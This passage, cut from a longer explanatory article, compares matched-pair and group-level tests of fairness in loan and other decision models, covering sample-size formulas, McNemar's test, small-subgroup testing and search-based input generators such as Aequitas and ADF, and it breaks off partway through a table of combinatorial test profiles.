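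Dwork and colleagues warn that poor selection of this kind can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. If the bank lends to purple applicants at random, more of them will probably default, and the bank can then cite the defaults as a reason to lend less to purple applicants. They mention a similar pattern in hiring, where some firms interview enough minority candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the best ones.

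### Unequal error rates

A pair test compares two decisions but doesn't check whether either was right, so it can miss large differences in error rates. Suppose the savings model approves 270 of the 300 green applicants who would repay (90%), but only 125 of the 250 purple applicants who would repay (50%). This could happen if many purple applicants have little savings but a steady income. The two decisions in each pair still match, because the model makes the same mistake about a green applicant with the same finances.

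Knowing the true outcomes does not help a pair test find this problem, because there are still no flips to count. When a model does produce flips, the outcomes help the tester interpret them. If the tester keeps only pairs made from the records of people who repaid, (b − c)/n is the equal opportunity gap within those pairs. However, the altered copy has no repayment history, so the tester must assume that it would also have repaid.

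A diverse set with true outcomes can also expose flips that cancel out in the approval rates. Suppose that all 50 profiles the cancelling model approves only when green would repay, and all 50 it approves only when purple would default. All 200 profiles it always approves would repay, as would 50 of the 200 it always refuses. Among the 300 profiles that would repay, the model approves 83% of green applicants and 67% of purple ones. Among the 200 that would default, it approves no green applicants and 25% of purple ones. The model therefore violates equalized odds, even though its overall approval rates are equal.

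### Why Themis's group score cannot exceed its causal score

Galhotra and colleagues prove that Themis's group score over all possible inputs is never higher than its causal score, which is the share of inputs whose output changes when only the protected attributes are changed.

With two races, this follows from the formulas for b and c. The set of all possible inputs contains each combination of income and savings once as green and once as purple, so it consists entirely of matched pairs. The group score is |b − c|/n and the causal score is (b + c)/n.

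With more than two races, the group score is the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates. That gap cannot exceed the share of profiles that get different decisions under the two races with those rates. The causal score counts all of these profiles, plus any whose decision changes only for another race, so it is at least as large as the group score.

The theorem implies that if the group score for race is above the user's threshold, the causal score must be above it too, so the user does not need to measure the causal score.

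The proof requires every profile to be equally common in each group, which is rarely true of real applicants. Among a bank's customers, neither a small group gap nor a low flip rate guarantees the other. The savings model, for instance, has no flips but a gap of 30 points.

### The scores that Themis measured

In the evaluation of 20 trained systems, the two scores were often close. The table shows some of the larger differences, all for systems trained on the census data:

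| System | Attribute tested | Group score | Causal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree designed to avoid gender discrimination | Gender | 0.52% | 11.27% |
| The same decision tree | Race | 36.55% | 38.40% |
| Logistic regression designed to avoid race discrimination | Gender | 8.90% | 7.20% |
| Standard logistic regression | Race | 0.02% | 2.80% |

The decision tree's gender scores resemble those of the cancelling model. If both scores are accurate, about 5.9% of profiles flipped in favour of one sex and 5.4% in favour of the other. A decision tree can produce this pattern because it sorts people into branches and can use gender differently in each branch. A test of the group score alone would have missed almost all of these flips.

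In seven cases the group score is higher than the causal score, which the theorem rules out. For example, the logistic regression designed to avoid race discrimination has a group score of 8.90% and a causal score of 7.20% for gender. The most likely reason is sampling error, since Themis estimates both scores from random inputs. Galhotra and colleagues measured the decision tree's causal score for race as 38.40%, then as 36.6% in a later experiment. The later experiment allowed a margin of error of 5 points at 99% confidence, and none of the seven differences is larger than 2 points.

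Sampling error can also exaggerate the difference between group and causal scores. A standard logistic regression adds a fixed amount to an applicant's score for each race, so all flips between two given races go in the same direction. Its group and causal scores should therefore be equal, and the difference between 0.02% and 2.80% is probably noise. The decision tree's difference of almost 11 points is much harder to explain as noise, especially since the second measurement of its gender score was 11.2%.

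Galhotra and colleagues also report that the tree's causal score rises from 11.2% for gender to 77.2% for gender, marital status and race together. They take this as evidence that a system can appear fair overall while discriminating heavily within some groups. This can happen, as in the cancelling model, but the 77.2% is weak evidence for it because the combined score counts every profile that flips when any of the three attributes changes, and race and marital status each scored about 36% alone.

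### How large a gap individual fairness allows

Pairs that change only race put no limit on the feature effect. The broader definition by Dwork and colleagues does, because it also restricts how differently a model may treat people whose finances are similar but not identical. They prove that the gap in approval rates between two groups S and T satisfies

group gap ≤ d_EM(S, T)

for any model that is individually fair under the distance d. Here d_EM is the earthmover distance, the lowest average cost that optimal transport, the matching method behind FlipTest, can achieve when pairing x with x′ costs d(x, x′).

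The proof is short when the groups are the same size, because each purple applicant can be matched with a different green one. Individual fairness requires the approval probabilities of two matched applicants to differ by no more than the distance between the applicants. The groups' approval rates therefore differ by at most the average distance across all the matches. This holds for every possible matching, including the one with the smallest average distance.

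For example, the three purple applicants who illustrated FlipTest's matching have savings of 2, 6 and 10 thousand, and the three green ones have 6, 10 and 14 thousand. If the distance d between two people is the difference in their savings divided by 40 thousand, matching by rank gives a distance of 4/40 in each pair. No other matching has a lower average, so the gap in approval rates can be at most 10 points. A model that approves each person with a probability of their savings divided by 40 thousand reaches this limit, approving on average 15% of the purple applicants and 25% of the green ones. Dwork and colleagues prove that some individually fair model always reaches the limit if no two people are more than distance 1 apart.

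Because of the theorem, a diverse set can also reveal a violation of individual fairness. If this bank measured a gap of 18 points that sampling error could not explain, the model would have to be treating at least one pair of applicants more differently than the distance permits. The bank would know this without testing any matched pairs, but it would not know which applicants were involved.

The limit is less useful for the narrow rule that changing only race must not change the decision. Under that rule, the distance d is 0 between people with identical finances and 1 between all others, so the earthmover distance is the share of people who have no exact match in the other group. In the table of four profiles, 70 of the 100 green applicants can be matched exactly with purple ones, so a model without flips can have a gap of up to 30 points. Approving everyone with the first two profiles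 produces this gap. Real applications have many more fields and far fewer exact matches, so the limit would often be close to 100 points.

### Whether closing the gap creates flips

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two loan advertisements, one of which offers better terms. A minority makes up 10% of the population. Credit scores divide people into two clusters that are far apart under the distance d, and the low-scoring cluster contains 90% of the minority but 10% of everyone else. Showing the worse advertisement to everyone in the low-scoring cluster and no one else is individually fair, but the share of people who see it is 80 percentage points higher in the minority than in the rest of the population.

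A hostile lender could exploit this by replacing the worse advertisement with an offensive one, which would drive away most of the minority and few other people. Requiring statistical parity as well would prevent this, but almost the only solutions left would be ones that ignore credit scores, such as showing everybody the better advertisement. Dwork and colleagues therefore suggest requiring parity and enforcing the individual condition strictly only within each group.

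A bank can create flips by closing a gap. The savings model has a feature effect of 30 points, so the bank can reach parity by adding a race effect of −30. Suppose it lowers the savings requirement for purple applicants until another 150 of them qualify. The model now approves 300 people in each group, but those 150 purple applicants would be refused if they were green. In pairs made from purple records, the flip rate rises from 0 to 30%.

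Benítez-Peña and colleagues make the same argument in general form. If a model's predictions differ between groups and a bank adjusts only those predictions, the adjustment has to depend on group membership. Some people who had the same prediction, and may have had identical features, must then receive different predictions. This is correct for a fixed model, but a bank can also train a new one. If both groups have the same income distribution, a model that uses only income would have no flips and no gap, although it might predict repayment less well.

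Experiments show that the conflict sometimes occurs in practice. The decision tree with a causal gender score of 11.27% came from research on avoiding gender discrimination, yet the four standard algorithms trained on the same data scored at most 0.32%. The tree's low group score suggests that its training balanced the overall rates without making individual decisions independent of gender. However, Galhotra and colleagues had to rebuild this system because its source code was not available.

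*Statistical Inference for Individual Fairness* (Maity, Xue and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways of training a model to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. None of the models received race or gender, so a pair test that changed only those attributes would have found no changed predictions. The researchers instead learned a distance from the data that ignores differences associated with race and gender. For each person, they searched for someone similar by that measure on whom the model performed worse, and calculated how many times larger the model's error was. They averaged these ratios and subtracted an allowance for sampling error. A result above 1.25, a threshold adapted from the four-fifths rule, counted as unfair.

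| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Gender gap in error rates | Individual unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 81.7% | −15.1 points | 3.68 |
| Group fairness | 80.0% | 0.1 points | 5.71 |
| Individual fairness | 76.5% | −7.4 points | 1.02 |

Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to high and low earners. The gap in the table is the average of the differences between the sexes in correct and mistaken predictions of a high income. Training for group fairness removed this gap but increased individual unfairness by about 55%. Training for individual fairness halved the gap and almost eliminated individual unfairness, but lowered accuracy by five points.

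These results come from one dataset and depend on a distance that the researchers had to estimate. On records from the COMPAS risk-scoring software, group training slightly reduced individual unfairness, although the model still failed the test every time. The experiment is good evidence that closing a group gap can harm individual fairness, but not that it always does.

### When both kinds of fairness can hold

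A model that approves everybody gives both members of every matched pair the same decision and approves every group at the same rate, so individual and group fairness are not strictly incompatible. Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, exclude such useless models and ask what happens if a bank achieves parity with the smallest possible squared changes to its predictions.

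Suppose a loan model outputs repayment scores for two equally large groups, green and purple, and the score distributions are identical except that green scores are 0.10 higher. The smallest change that achieves parity lowers every green score by 0.05 and raises every purple score by 0.05. A green and a purple applicant who both started at 0.65 now have scores of 0.60 and 0.70. This breaks the Lipschitz condition, because the two applicants are at distance zero and must receive the same score. Multiplying the allowed difference by a constant doesn't help, because any constant times zero is zero. Xu and Strohmer prove that this conflict arises whenever the original predictions lack parity, and that even a partial adjustment of this kind breaks the condition.

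Both can hold if the individual condition includes some tolerance. Suppose people whose original scores are within ε of each other must end up with scores within δ. Xu and Strohmer prove that the adjustment meets this requirement if it changes no score by more than

(δ − ε)/2.

In the example, the largest change is 0.05, so if ε is 0.01, a δ of 0.11 is enough for full parity. If δ is only 0.06, the bank can safely make half of each change, which reduces the gap between the groups' scores from 0.10 to 0.05.

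The tolerance δ works like the threshold below which a tester does not count a score difference as a flip. The 0.65 applicants still receive scores 0.10 apart, but the bank has decided that a difference of this size is acceptable. That may be reasonable if a loan officer considers the score alongside other evidence. It is harder to defend if the bank refuses everyone below 0.65, because the difference then determines who gets a loan.

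The theorem covers only the adjustments that change the predictions least. It does not rule out a model that gives up some accuracy to satisfy both kinds of fairness, such as one that uses only income. Benítez-Peña and colleagues cite this work for a broader claim, that under common conditions the two kinds are compatible only in trivial cases. Their review also mentions researchers who think some of these trade-offs come from biased data rather than from mathematics.

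### Binns's argument that the conflict is only apparent

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the real disagreement is about why groups differ. If a university believes that discrimination causes unequal scores on an admissions test, it can demand equal admission rates, or it can keep individual fairness and change its definition of similar people. For example, if it estimates that discrimination lowers one group's scores by 100 points on average, it can treat an applicant from that group with 1,500 points as similar to an applicant from outside the group with 1,600.

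A university that thinks the difference comes from personal choices can instead compare the raw scores. Binns matches this view with equal calibration, a group measure that requires predictions to be equally reliable in each group. For instance, if a model gives people an 80% chance of graduating, 80% of those people in each group should graduate. Equal calibration allows admission rates to differ between groups when graduation rates differ.

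Binns accepts that the raw comparison conflicts with statistical parity, but says this is because the two make opposite assumptions. Combining adjusted scores with equal calibration would produce the same conflict in reverse. Binns also rejects the idea that only individual fairness treats people as individuals, because an individually fair model still judges each person by generalising from others with the same features.

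Whether a pair test and a group test give the same result can depend on how the tester builds the pairs. Suppose discrimination has lowered every purple applicant's savings by 8,000, and the groups are otherwise identical. A bank compensates by using a model that requires savings of 20,000 from green applicants and 12,000 from purple ones. The model approves the same share of each group, so it passes the group test. If the tester changes only the race of a purple applicant with savings of 15,000, the decision changes from approval to refusal. If the tester also raises the savings to 23,000, as in the counterfactual method of Kusner and colleagues, the model approves both versions and passes the pair test too.

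The argument does not remove the practical disagreement, because people still have to decide how much of a difference between groups is due to discrimination. Binns acknowledges that this is hard to establish, empirically and politically. In his example, a bank's records show men repaying more often than women, but part of the difference may exist because clerks were more lenient with men about deadlines.

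The two tests can also disagree when a difference has several causes. If discrimination explains only 4,000 of the 8,000 difference in savings, the bank might require 16,000 from purple applicants. Pairs that change race and adjust savings by 4,000 would then show no flips. But purple applicants would still have a lower approval rate, so the bank should expect a group gap even in a model it considers fair.

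## How many inputs and labels each kind of test needs

The amount of data a fairness test needs depends mostly on whether the tester wants to know if a model's decision ever flips within a matched pair, how often it flips, or how large the gap between groups is. One matched pair can prove that race changes a loan decision, but measuring a small gap between real groups can take thousands of people.

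### Finding a flip and estimating the flip rate

The number of random pairs needed to find a first flip depends on how common flips are. If p is the flip rate, the chance that n random pairs contain no flip is (1 − p)ⁿ. When one application in 1,000 flips, a tester needs about 3,000 random pairs for a 95% chance of finding at least one flip.

The same formula shows what a tester can conclude after finding no flips. The 95% upper bound on the flip rate is the value of p that satisfies

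(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 100 draws contain no flip, Themis can stop and report a score of exactly 0, but we can conclude only that the flip rate is probably below 3%. At a bank with 50,000 similar applicants a year, that could still mean up to 1,500 people whose decision depends on their race. The bound requires random draws, so a guided search that finds no flips doesn't provide one, although guided searches usually find flips faster.

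Estimating the flip rate itself takes more pairs. For 95% confidence and a margin of error e, the tester needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e².

Estimating the flip rate to within 1 percentage point takes 380 pairs if the rate is 1%, about 1,800 if it is 5% and about 8,100 if it is 30%. The first figure is misleadingly low, because the margin is as large as the rate itself. Estimating a 1% flip rate to within 0.2 points takes about 9,500 pairs. None of these pairs needs a true label, and a computer can generate them all.

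### A gap between two independent groups

To plan a test for a group gap, the tester chooses two probabilities. A significance level of 5% means that a model with no gap has a 5% chance of failing the test. A power of 80% means that a model with a gap of the assumed size has an 80% chance of failing it. If the approval rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

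The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For approval rates of 50% and 45%, the formula gives about 1,560 people per group, or 3,120 in total. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a more general version, in which n is the total for both groups:

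n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [σ₁²/s + σ₂²/(1 − s)]/(gap − tolerance)².

Here s is the share of the sample that comes from the first group. For approval rates, σ² is p(1 − p). The tolerance is the largest gap the tester will accept. If the bank accepts a gap of 3 points, a real gap of 5 points exceeds the tolerance by only 2, and the test needs about 9,800 people per group instead of 1,560.

The total is smallest when each group's share of the sample is proportional to its σ. For approval rates near 50%, this means groups of almost equal size. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a model predicts high incomes for 44% of white people and 35% of Black people. Detecting this gap takes 855 people at the best allocation. But Black people make up less than 7% of the survey records in the example. By the same formula, a sample with that composition would need about 3,400 people, because most of the uncertainty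 would come from the small group.

The same model correctly identified 79% of white high earners and 68% of Black ones. Detecting this gap takes 1,379 people, even though it is slightly larger, because only high earners contribute to it. Detecting a 0.3-point gap in the share of low-income predictions that are correct would take 846,671 people.

These calculations require a guess at the rates before the test begins. Singh and colleagues suggest taking them from training data, earlier audits or a small pilot study. They warn that using a pilot to set the size of the main study can bias the estimated gap, and recommend combining the estimates from the pilot and the main study to avoid this.

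### McNemar's test for matched pairs

In a set of matched pairs, the gap is (b − c)/n, where b pairs favour green and c favour purple. McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, checks whether b and c differ by more than chance would explain. If neither race has an overall advantage, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The tester calculates

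(b − c)²/(b + c)

and counts the difference as significant at the 5% level if the result exceeds 3.84.

With only a few flips, exact coin-toss probabilities are more accurate. Five tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, and six do so 3.1% of the time, so a test with fewer than six flips can't be significant at the 5% level. The three flips in the ten applications submitted by hand prove that the model uses race, but they can't show which race it favours overall.

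If F is the flip rate and G is the gap, the number of pairs needed for 5% significance and 80% power is

n = (1.96√F + 0.84√(F − G²))²/G².

For a gap of 5 points and a flip rate of 10%, this gives about 310 pairs, or 620 runs of the model. The tester would expect about 23 flips in favour of green and 8 in favour of purple. McNemar's formula gives 7.3 for those counts.

The table compares the two designs for several gaps, with a 50% approval rate for green applicants and a 10% flip rate.

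| Gap | People in each independent group | Matched pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 76 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 310 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 7,850 |

Pairs need fewer runs because both versions of an application have the same finances. When a tester draws separate groups, the green sample may happen to contain richer people than the purple one, and the test needs enough people for these differences to average out. The 90% of pairs that don't flip each contribute a difference of zero, so only the flips add uncertainty. In the example with a 5-point gap, the variance of one pair's difference is F − G², or 0.0975. For one person drawn from each of two independent groups, the variance of the difference is 0.4975, about five times as large.

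Pairing saves fewer inputs as flips become more common. With the same 5-point gap, the test needs about 630 pairs at a flip rate of 20% and about 1,570 at 50%, which is no better than using independent groups. Two unrelated applicants would get different decisions that often if their approval rates were 50% and 45%. A language model that answers partly at random adds flips in both directions, which also removes some of the advantage of pairing.

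To estimate the gap among its real customers, the bank needs real applicants from both groups, and the formula for independent groups applies. The 310 pairs do not measure this gap because they hold income and savings fixed. The savings model, for instance, has a 30-point gap but would produce no flips with any number of pairs.

### Themis's test counts

Galhotra and colleagues counted the tests Themis needed to find every set of input fields with a discrimination score of at least 75%, at 99% confidence and with a 5-point margin of error. Without pruning, which skips any set of fields containing a smaller set already above the threshold, the search on the credit data took 934,230 tests for group scores and 29,623 for causal scores.

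The group search probably took about 32 times as many tests because of how Themis samples, though Galhotra and colleagues do not explain the difference. For a group score, Themis draws a new random sample for every combination of the chosen fields' values. Each sample can require up to 664 inputs at this confidence and margin. Three fields with four values each have 64 combinations, so their group score can take about 42,500 runs. For a causal score, Themis draws one sample of up to 664 inputs and alters each input only until the decision changes. If the first alteration usually changes the decision, the estimate takes about 1,300 runs.

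Most of this advantage disappears when a tester checks one attribute with two values. A group score then needs two samples and a causal score needs two versions of each input, so both take up to 1,328 runs. Causal scores still need fewer runs if flips are rare, because the margin of error for a given number of pairs is smaller when the flip rate p is close to 0. At a flip rate of 5%, about 130 pairs are enough for a 5-point margin, although that margin is as large as the rate.

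Pruning can also remove most of the difference between the group and causal searches. For one system trained on the credit data, it reduced the group search to 113 tests and the causal search to 72. Pruning works best when small sets of fields already exceed the threshold. It helped little for a system trained on the census data, where the group search still took 6.6 million tests and the causal search about 200,000.

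All these tests use generated inputs, so they take computing time but don't require recruiting anyone. Studies of real groups have different limits.

### Small subgroups

Combining n two-valued attributes makes 2ⁿ subgroups, so the number of subgroups grows quickly as a tester adds attributes. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives a European example with three two-valued attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which make 2,592 subgroups. A test with 1,560 people per subgroup would need about 4 million people, and many of the subgroups may not have that many members.

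New York City's rule on hiring tools has a smaller example, in which the selection rate for 17 Native American or Alaska Native women was 11 percentage points below that of white men. Detecting a gap of that size takes about 320 people in each group, so 17 are too few to show whether the difference was more than chance.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) examined the same difficulty in a clinical audit in *KAISEN*. They generated 12,000 synthetic patients for each of 16 diseases and grouped them by 15 characteristics, such as race, income and insurance, and by three combinations of these. The median of the 78 resulting groups had 308 patients available for testing, and the smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. *KAISEN* estimates that a test needs about 8,000 patients per group to detect a 5-point gap in error rates with 80% power.

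The paper's power table does not quite match this figure. It lists 73% power for 8,000 patients per group and 88% for 12,000, which suggests that 80% power requires nearly 10,000. Another column gives 1.6 points as the smallest detectable gap with 8,000 patients. If that were right, the power to detect a 5-point gap would be almost 100% rather than 73%.

An independent calculation supports a figure near 8,000 for the rarest disease. Only patients who have the disease count when measuring gaps in the share of cases a model detects. With the 30% rate that Roy and colleagues use in their formula, detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,320 such patients per group. That requires a group of about 7,800 patients for the rarest disease, which 17% of patients have, and about 3,500 for the most common, which 38% have. A group of 308 is too small for either, since only about 50 to 120 of its patients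 would have the disease. Two groups of that size could reliably reveal only gaps of at least 17 to 25 points, depending on the disease.

Group size also affected which disparities Roy and colleagues could confirm. The average gap between racial groups was 27 points, and it was significant for 11 of the 16 diseases. The gap between people with and without secure access to food was only 19 points but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine patients with the disease on average, while the smaller food-security group had 123. The gap between age groups was 11 points and was never significant, but the test could reliably detect only age gaps above 33 points, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the model treats age groups equally.

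The combination of race and insurance had the largest gap, at 70 points, but its smallest group contained about three patients with the disease. By the paper's formula, the smallest detectable gap was 102 points, and a gap cannot exceed 100. Race and insurance form 14 groups, which allow 91 comparisons, and the largest of 91 imprecise gaps will usually be large even if the model is fair. Roy and colleagues did not test these combinations for significance and do not present them as findings.

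*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) reports a more direct experiment. Its data generator gave a large reference group an 85% chance of a correct favourable prediction and some small subgroups a 70% chance, a gap of 15 points. The researchers then varied the number of people in each subgroup whose true label was favourable:

| Members with a favourable true label | Share of runs in which the test certified the gap |
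|---|---|
| 5 | 9% |
| 30 | 52% |
| 120 | 95% |

The subgroups were four times as large as the numbers in the left column, because half of the members had the other label and the researchers held back half of the data. In a related experiment with the same generator, the test also certified a gap in 7% of subgroups that had none. For subgroups with five relevant members, the test was therefore barely more likely to certify a gap when there was a real one of 15 points than when there was none.

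These results are better than the formula for two equal groups would suggest, because each subgroup was compared with a very large population. The large group's rate is estimated almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small group. For this gap, the small group needs about 73 members with a favourable label to give 80% power. If the comparison group were equally small, each group would need about 120.

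*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a subgroup without a certified gap as unresolved, and reporting its size, its observed gap and the smallest gap the test could have detected. The tester can collect more data or merge related subgroups. If people suspect harm in a group too small to test, the paper recommends examining how the system makes decisions and which features it uses. Matched pairs can help show whether the system uses the sensitive attribute directly, even in a small subgroup, because a tester can write 310 pairs of applications for a subgroup with only five real members.

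### Tests that adapt to group size

A fixed threshold treats a gap of 10 points the same whether a group has 10 members or 10,000. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the test according to the available data. The method counts the favourable and unfavourable decisions in the subgroup and in the rest of the population. If all four counts are at least 30, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap by its estimated standard error and assumes the result follows a normal distribution.

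That assumption can fail badly in small groups. If a model approves all five members of a subgroup, the estimated standard error of their approval rate is zero, so a chance result looks like strong evidence. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compared the Wald statistic with the likelihood-ratio statistic, which does not divide by an estimated standard error. In about a tenth of subgroups with fewer than ten relevant members, the Wald statistic was at least 37 times as large as the likelihood-ratio statistic.

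Ferrara and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian test when any of the four counts is below 30. They start by treating all combinations of approval rates as equally likely, then update those probabilities with the observed decisions. They draw many pairs of approval rates from the updated probabilities and calculate the gap in each pair. If the middle 95% of those gaps does not include zero, they report a violation.

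Ferrara and colleagues tried the adaptive test on 20 random train-test splits of the COMPAS court records. For one small subgroup, a fixed threshold of 10 points would have reported unfairness in about half of the splits, while the adaptive test never did. On census data, they found a large group with a significant gap that the fixed threshold missed.

No test can reveal much about a very small group. If a model refuses half of all applicants, the adaptive test finds a disadvantage in a subgroup of ten only if the model refuses at least nine of them. If the model refuses 90% of all applicants, the test needs at least 35 people from a subgroup to find a disadvantage, even when the model refuses every one of them. This is because the model would refuse all of 35 randomly chosen applicants with a probability of 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%.

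The result for a small group can also depend on the test's starting assumption. Himmelreich and colleagues compare an optimist, who presumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, with a pessimist, who presumes it is unfair. Both require a minimum accuracy in every group instead of equal accuracy across groups. Suppose the minimum is 70% and a group has 30 members. By their formulas, the optimist rejects the model only if it is correct for 16 or fewer members, while the pessimist accepts it only if it is correct for 25 or more. From 17 to 24, the optimist accepts the model and the pessimist rejects it. For a group of 1,000, they disagree only when accuracy is between about 67.5% and 72.4%.

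The pessimist's rule gives a company a reason to collect more data, because a small sample counts against its model. Under the optimist's rule, a company can benefit from knowing little about small groups. The pessimist's rule seems more suitable where mistakes cause serious harm, although it may keep a good model out of use just because some group is rare.

Himmelreich and colleagues criticise another way of handling small groups, which is to multiply each group's gap by its share of the population. This makes the calculation more stable, but it removes protection from the groups that may need it most. If the limit on the weighted gap is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never fail the test, even if the model is wrong about every member.

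### Multiple comparisons

A tester who checks many subgroups will find some apparent violations by chance. With 2,592 independent tests at the 5% level, a completely fair model would produce about 130 false alarms. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, which increases the sample size needed. Detecting a gap between approval rates of 50% and 45% with 80% power requires about 1,560 people per group for one comparison, 2,650 for ten comparisons, and 5,200 for 2,592 comparisons.

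The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported violations. Each test has a p-value, which measures how surprising its result would be if there were no gap. For m tests, the tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the highest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the tests up to that rank as violations.

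*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* used this procedure to count gaps in correct favourable predictions. An ordinary model trained on COMPAS records had significant gaps in about 27 of 35 subgroups. A model trained on German credit records had significant gaps in an average of 0.3 of 31 subgroups. The credit model may be fairer, but its test set had only 500 people, which could have been too few to detect many real gaps.

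A search for a single flip needs no correction for multiple testing if the model always gives the same answer to the same input, because every flip is then a real difference in the model's output, however many pairs are tested. A tester who uses McNemar's test for many attributes or subgroups does need a correction, because the difference found by any one test could have arisen by chance.

### The cost of people, labels and model runs

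Tests that use true labels need more people. A test for equal opportunity uses only people who repaid, so if 60% of applicants would repay, finding 1,560 repayers in each group takes 2,600 applicants per group. The bank also has to lend to applicants its model would refuse, and wait to see who repays. The defaults and the delay could easily cost more than the rest of the test.

Recruitment can be expensive even without such labels. Sony AI paid about $156 per person in the final set for the images in FHIBE. At that price, two groups of 1,560 people would cost almost $490,000, not including quality checks and legal work. Singh and colleagues note that outside auditors may have to run surveys, buy data or pay for access to a model, because developers are often unwilling to share their data.

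Matched pairs avoid most of this work, but not all of it. A test with 310 pairs takes 620 runs, compared with 3,120 for two independent groups of 1,560. If a language model's answers vary and the tester runs every version five times, the 310 pairs take 3,100 runs, almost as many as the independent groups. Someone may also have to check that each altered application describes a plausible person. A program can do this for a simple loan form, but for medical notes or job applications, checking 310 pairs can take an expert several days.

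## How much of the input space and the population each kind of test covers

A tester can run every input a model accepts and still know little about how the model treats real applicants. Suppose the loan model accepts incomes from 20,000 to 80,000 and savings from 0 to 20,000, both in whole thousands. That allows 1,281 financial profiles, and a computer can easily test each one as both green and purple. The model in the ten-application example approves green applicants when income plus savings is at least 50,000, and purple applicants when income alone is at least 45,000. The decision changes with the applicant's color for 135 profiles, so the exact flip rate over all possible inputs is 10.5%.

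The rate among applicants can be very different. In the earlier example with four profiles, 70 of the 200 applicants (35%) had a profile that flips. Covering the possible inputs is therefore a separate goal from covering the people who apply. Pair generators are mostly designed for the first goal, and diverse sets for the second.

### Possible inputs and real records

*Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* uses eight datasets that allow between 9.2 million and 4.13 quadrillion distinct inputs. These are four of them:

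| Dataset | Real records | Possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Law school | 20,708 | 9.2 million |
| Adult census | 45,222 | 4.81 billion |
| German credit | 1,000 | 8.85 billion |
| KDD | 284,556 | 4.13 quadrillion |

At a million runs per second, a computer would take about 9 seconds to run all the law school inputs and about 130 years to run all the KDD inputs. The number of possible inputs grows this fast because each new field multiplies it by the number of values that field can take.

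Real records make up a tiny part of these spaces. The law school data has one record for about every 440 possible inputs, and the KDD data has one for every 14.5 billion. Many of the other inputs describe people who could not exist, but some describe future applicants whose exact combination of values does not yet appear in the records. A tester who uses only past records will miss flips among those applicants.

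### Two-phase search

Most pair generators don't try to cover the whole space. They look for one flip and then search around it. Aequitas, the tool by Udeshi and colleagues, pioneered this approach:

1. Global search: draw inputs at random from the whole input space, run every version of each one, and keep those that flip.
2. Local search: take one of these flips and slightly change a field other than the sensitive attribute, for instance by adding or subtracting 1.
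3. Run every version of the new input, record it if it also flips, and repeat.

The local search works because a small change to an input usually has little effect on a model's output, so the neighbours of a flip are often flips too. Aequitas has three versions of this search. The simplest changes a random field in a random direction. The second learns which direction of change tends to produce flips, and the third also learns which fields to change.

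Such a search can miss a whole region of flips in the loan model. The model's 135 flips form two separate regions. In one, 120 profiles with fairly large savings favour green. In the other, 15 profiles with incomes from 45,000 to 49,000 and small savings favour purple. No single step of 1,000 in income or savings leads from one region to the other. Application 3, with an income of 40,000 and savings of 15,000, is a flip in favour of green, as are all four applications one such step away. A local search that starts there and only moves from flip to flip could find all 120 flips in favour of green and none in favour of purple. The global search has to find the smaller region, and each random draw has only a 1.2% chance of landing there.

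Later tools replaced much of the random choice. ADF, a tool for neural networks, uses gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each field. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. ADF sorts real records into clusters and takes starting points from each cluster in turn, so that they are not all alike. In the global phase, it changes these records to make the outputs of two similar inputs differ as much as possible. In the local phase, it changes the fields with the smallest gradients, because these changes are least likely to undo the flip. The tester needs access to the inside of the network to calculate gradients.

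ExpGA does not need that access. According to *Search-Based Fairness Testing* (Mamman, Imam and colleagues, 2023), it first uses an explanation method to pick inputs for which the model's decision is likely to depend on the sensitive attribute. A genetic algorithm then produces new inputs from them, usually by combining and randomly altering the most promising ones over many generations.

Ma and colleagues note that the number of flips these tools find grows in proportion to the number of flips among their starting points. Their method, I&D, trains a second model on data with altered sensitive attributes and looks for flips among the records on which the two models disagree. When they used the results as starting points for four existing tools, including Aequitas and ADF, the average number of flips found in the same models rose from 1,803 to 3,038.

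A guided search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of fairness. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, gave four tools an hour each to test a model trained on law school records. Two guided tools found no flips, but Themis, which draws inputs at random, found 75, and ExpGA found 18,481.

### Combinatorial sampling

A tester can instead use combinatorial testing to spread the inputs evenly over combinations of values. The tester assumes that most failures depend on only a few fields at once, and so chooses a small set of inputs that contains every combination of values for any two fields.

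Suppose a loan application has four fields besides race, and each can be low, medium or high. There are 81 possible profiles, but these nine include every pair of values:

| Profile | Income | Savings | Debt | Years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | low | low | low | low |
| 2 | low | medium | medium | medium |
| 3 | low | high | high | high |
| 4 | medium | low | medium | high |
| 5 | medium | medium | high | low |
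| 6 | medium | high | low | medium |
| 7 | high | low | high | medium |
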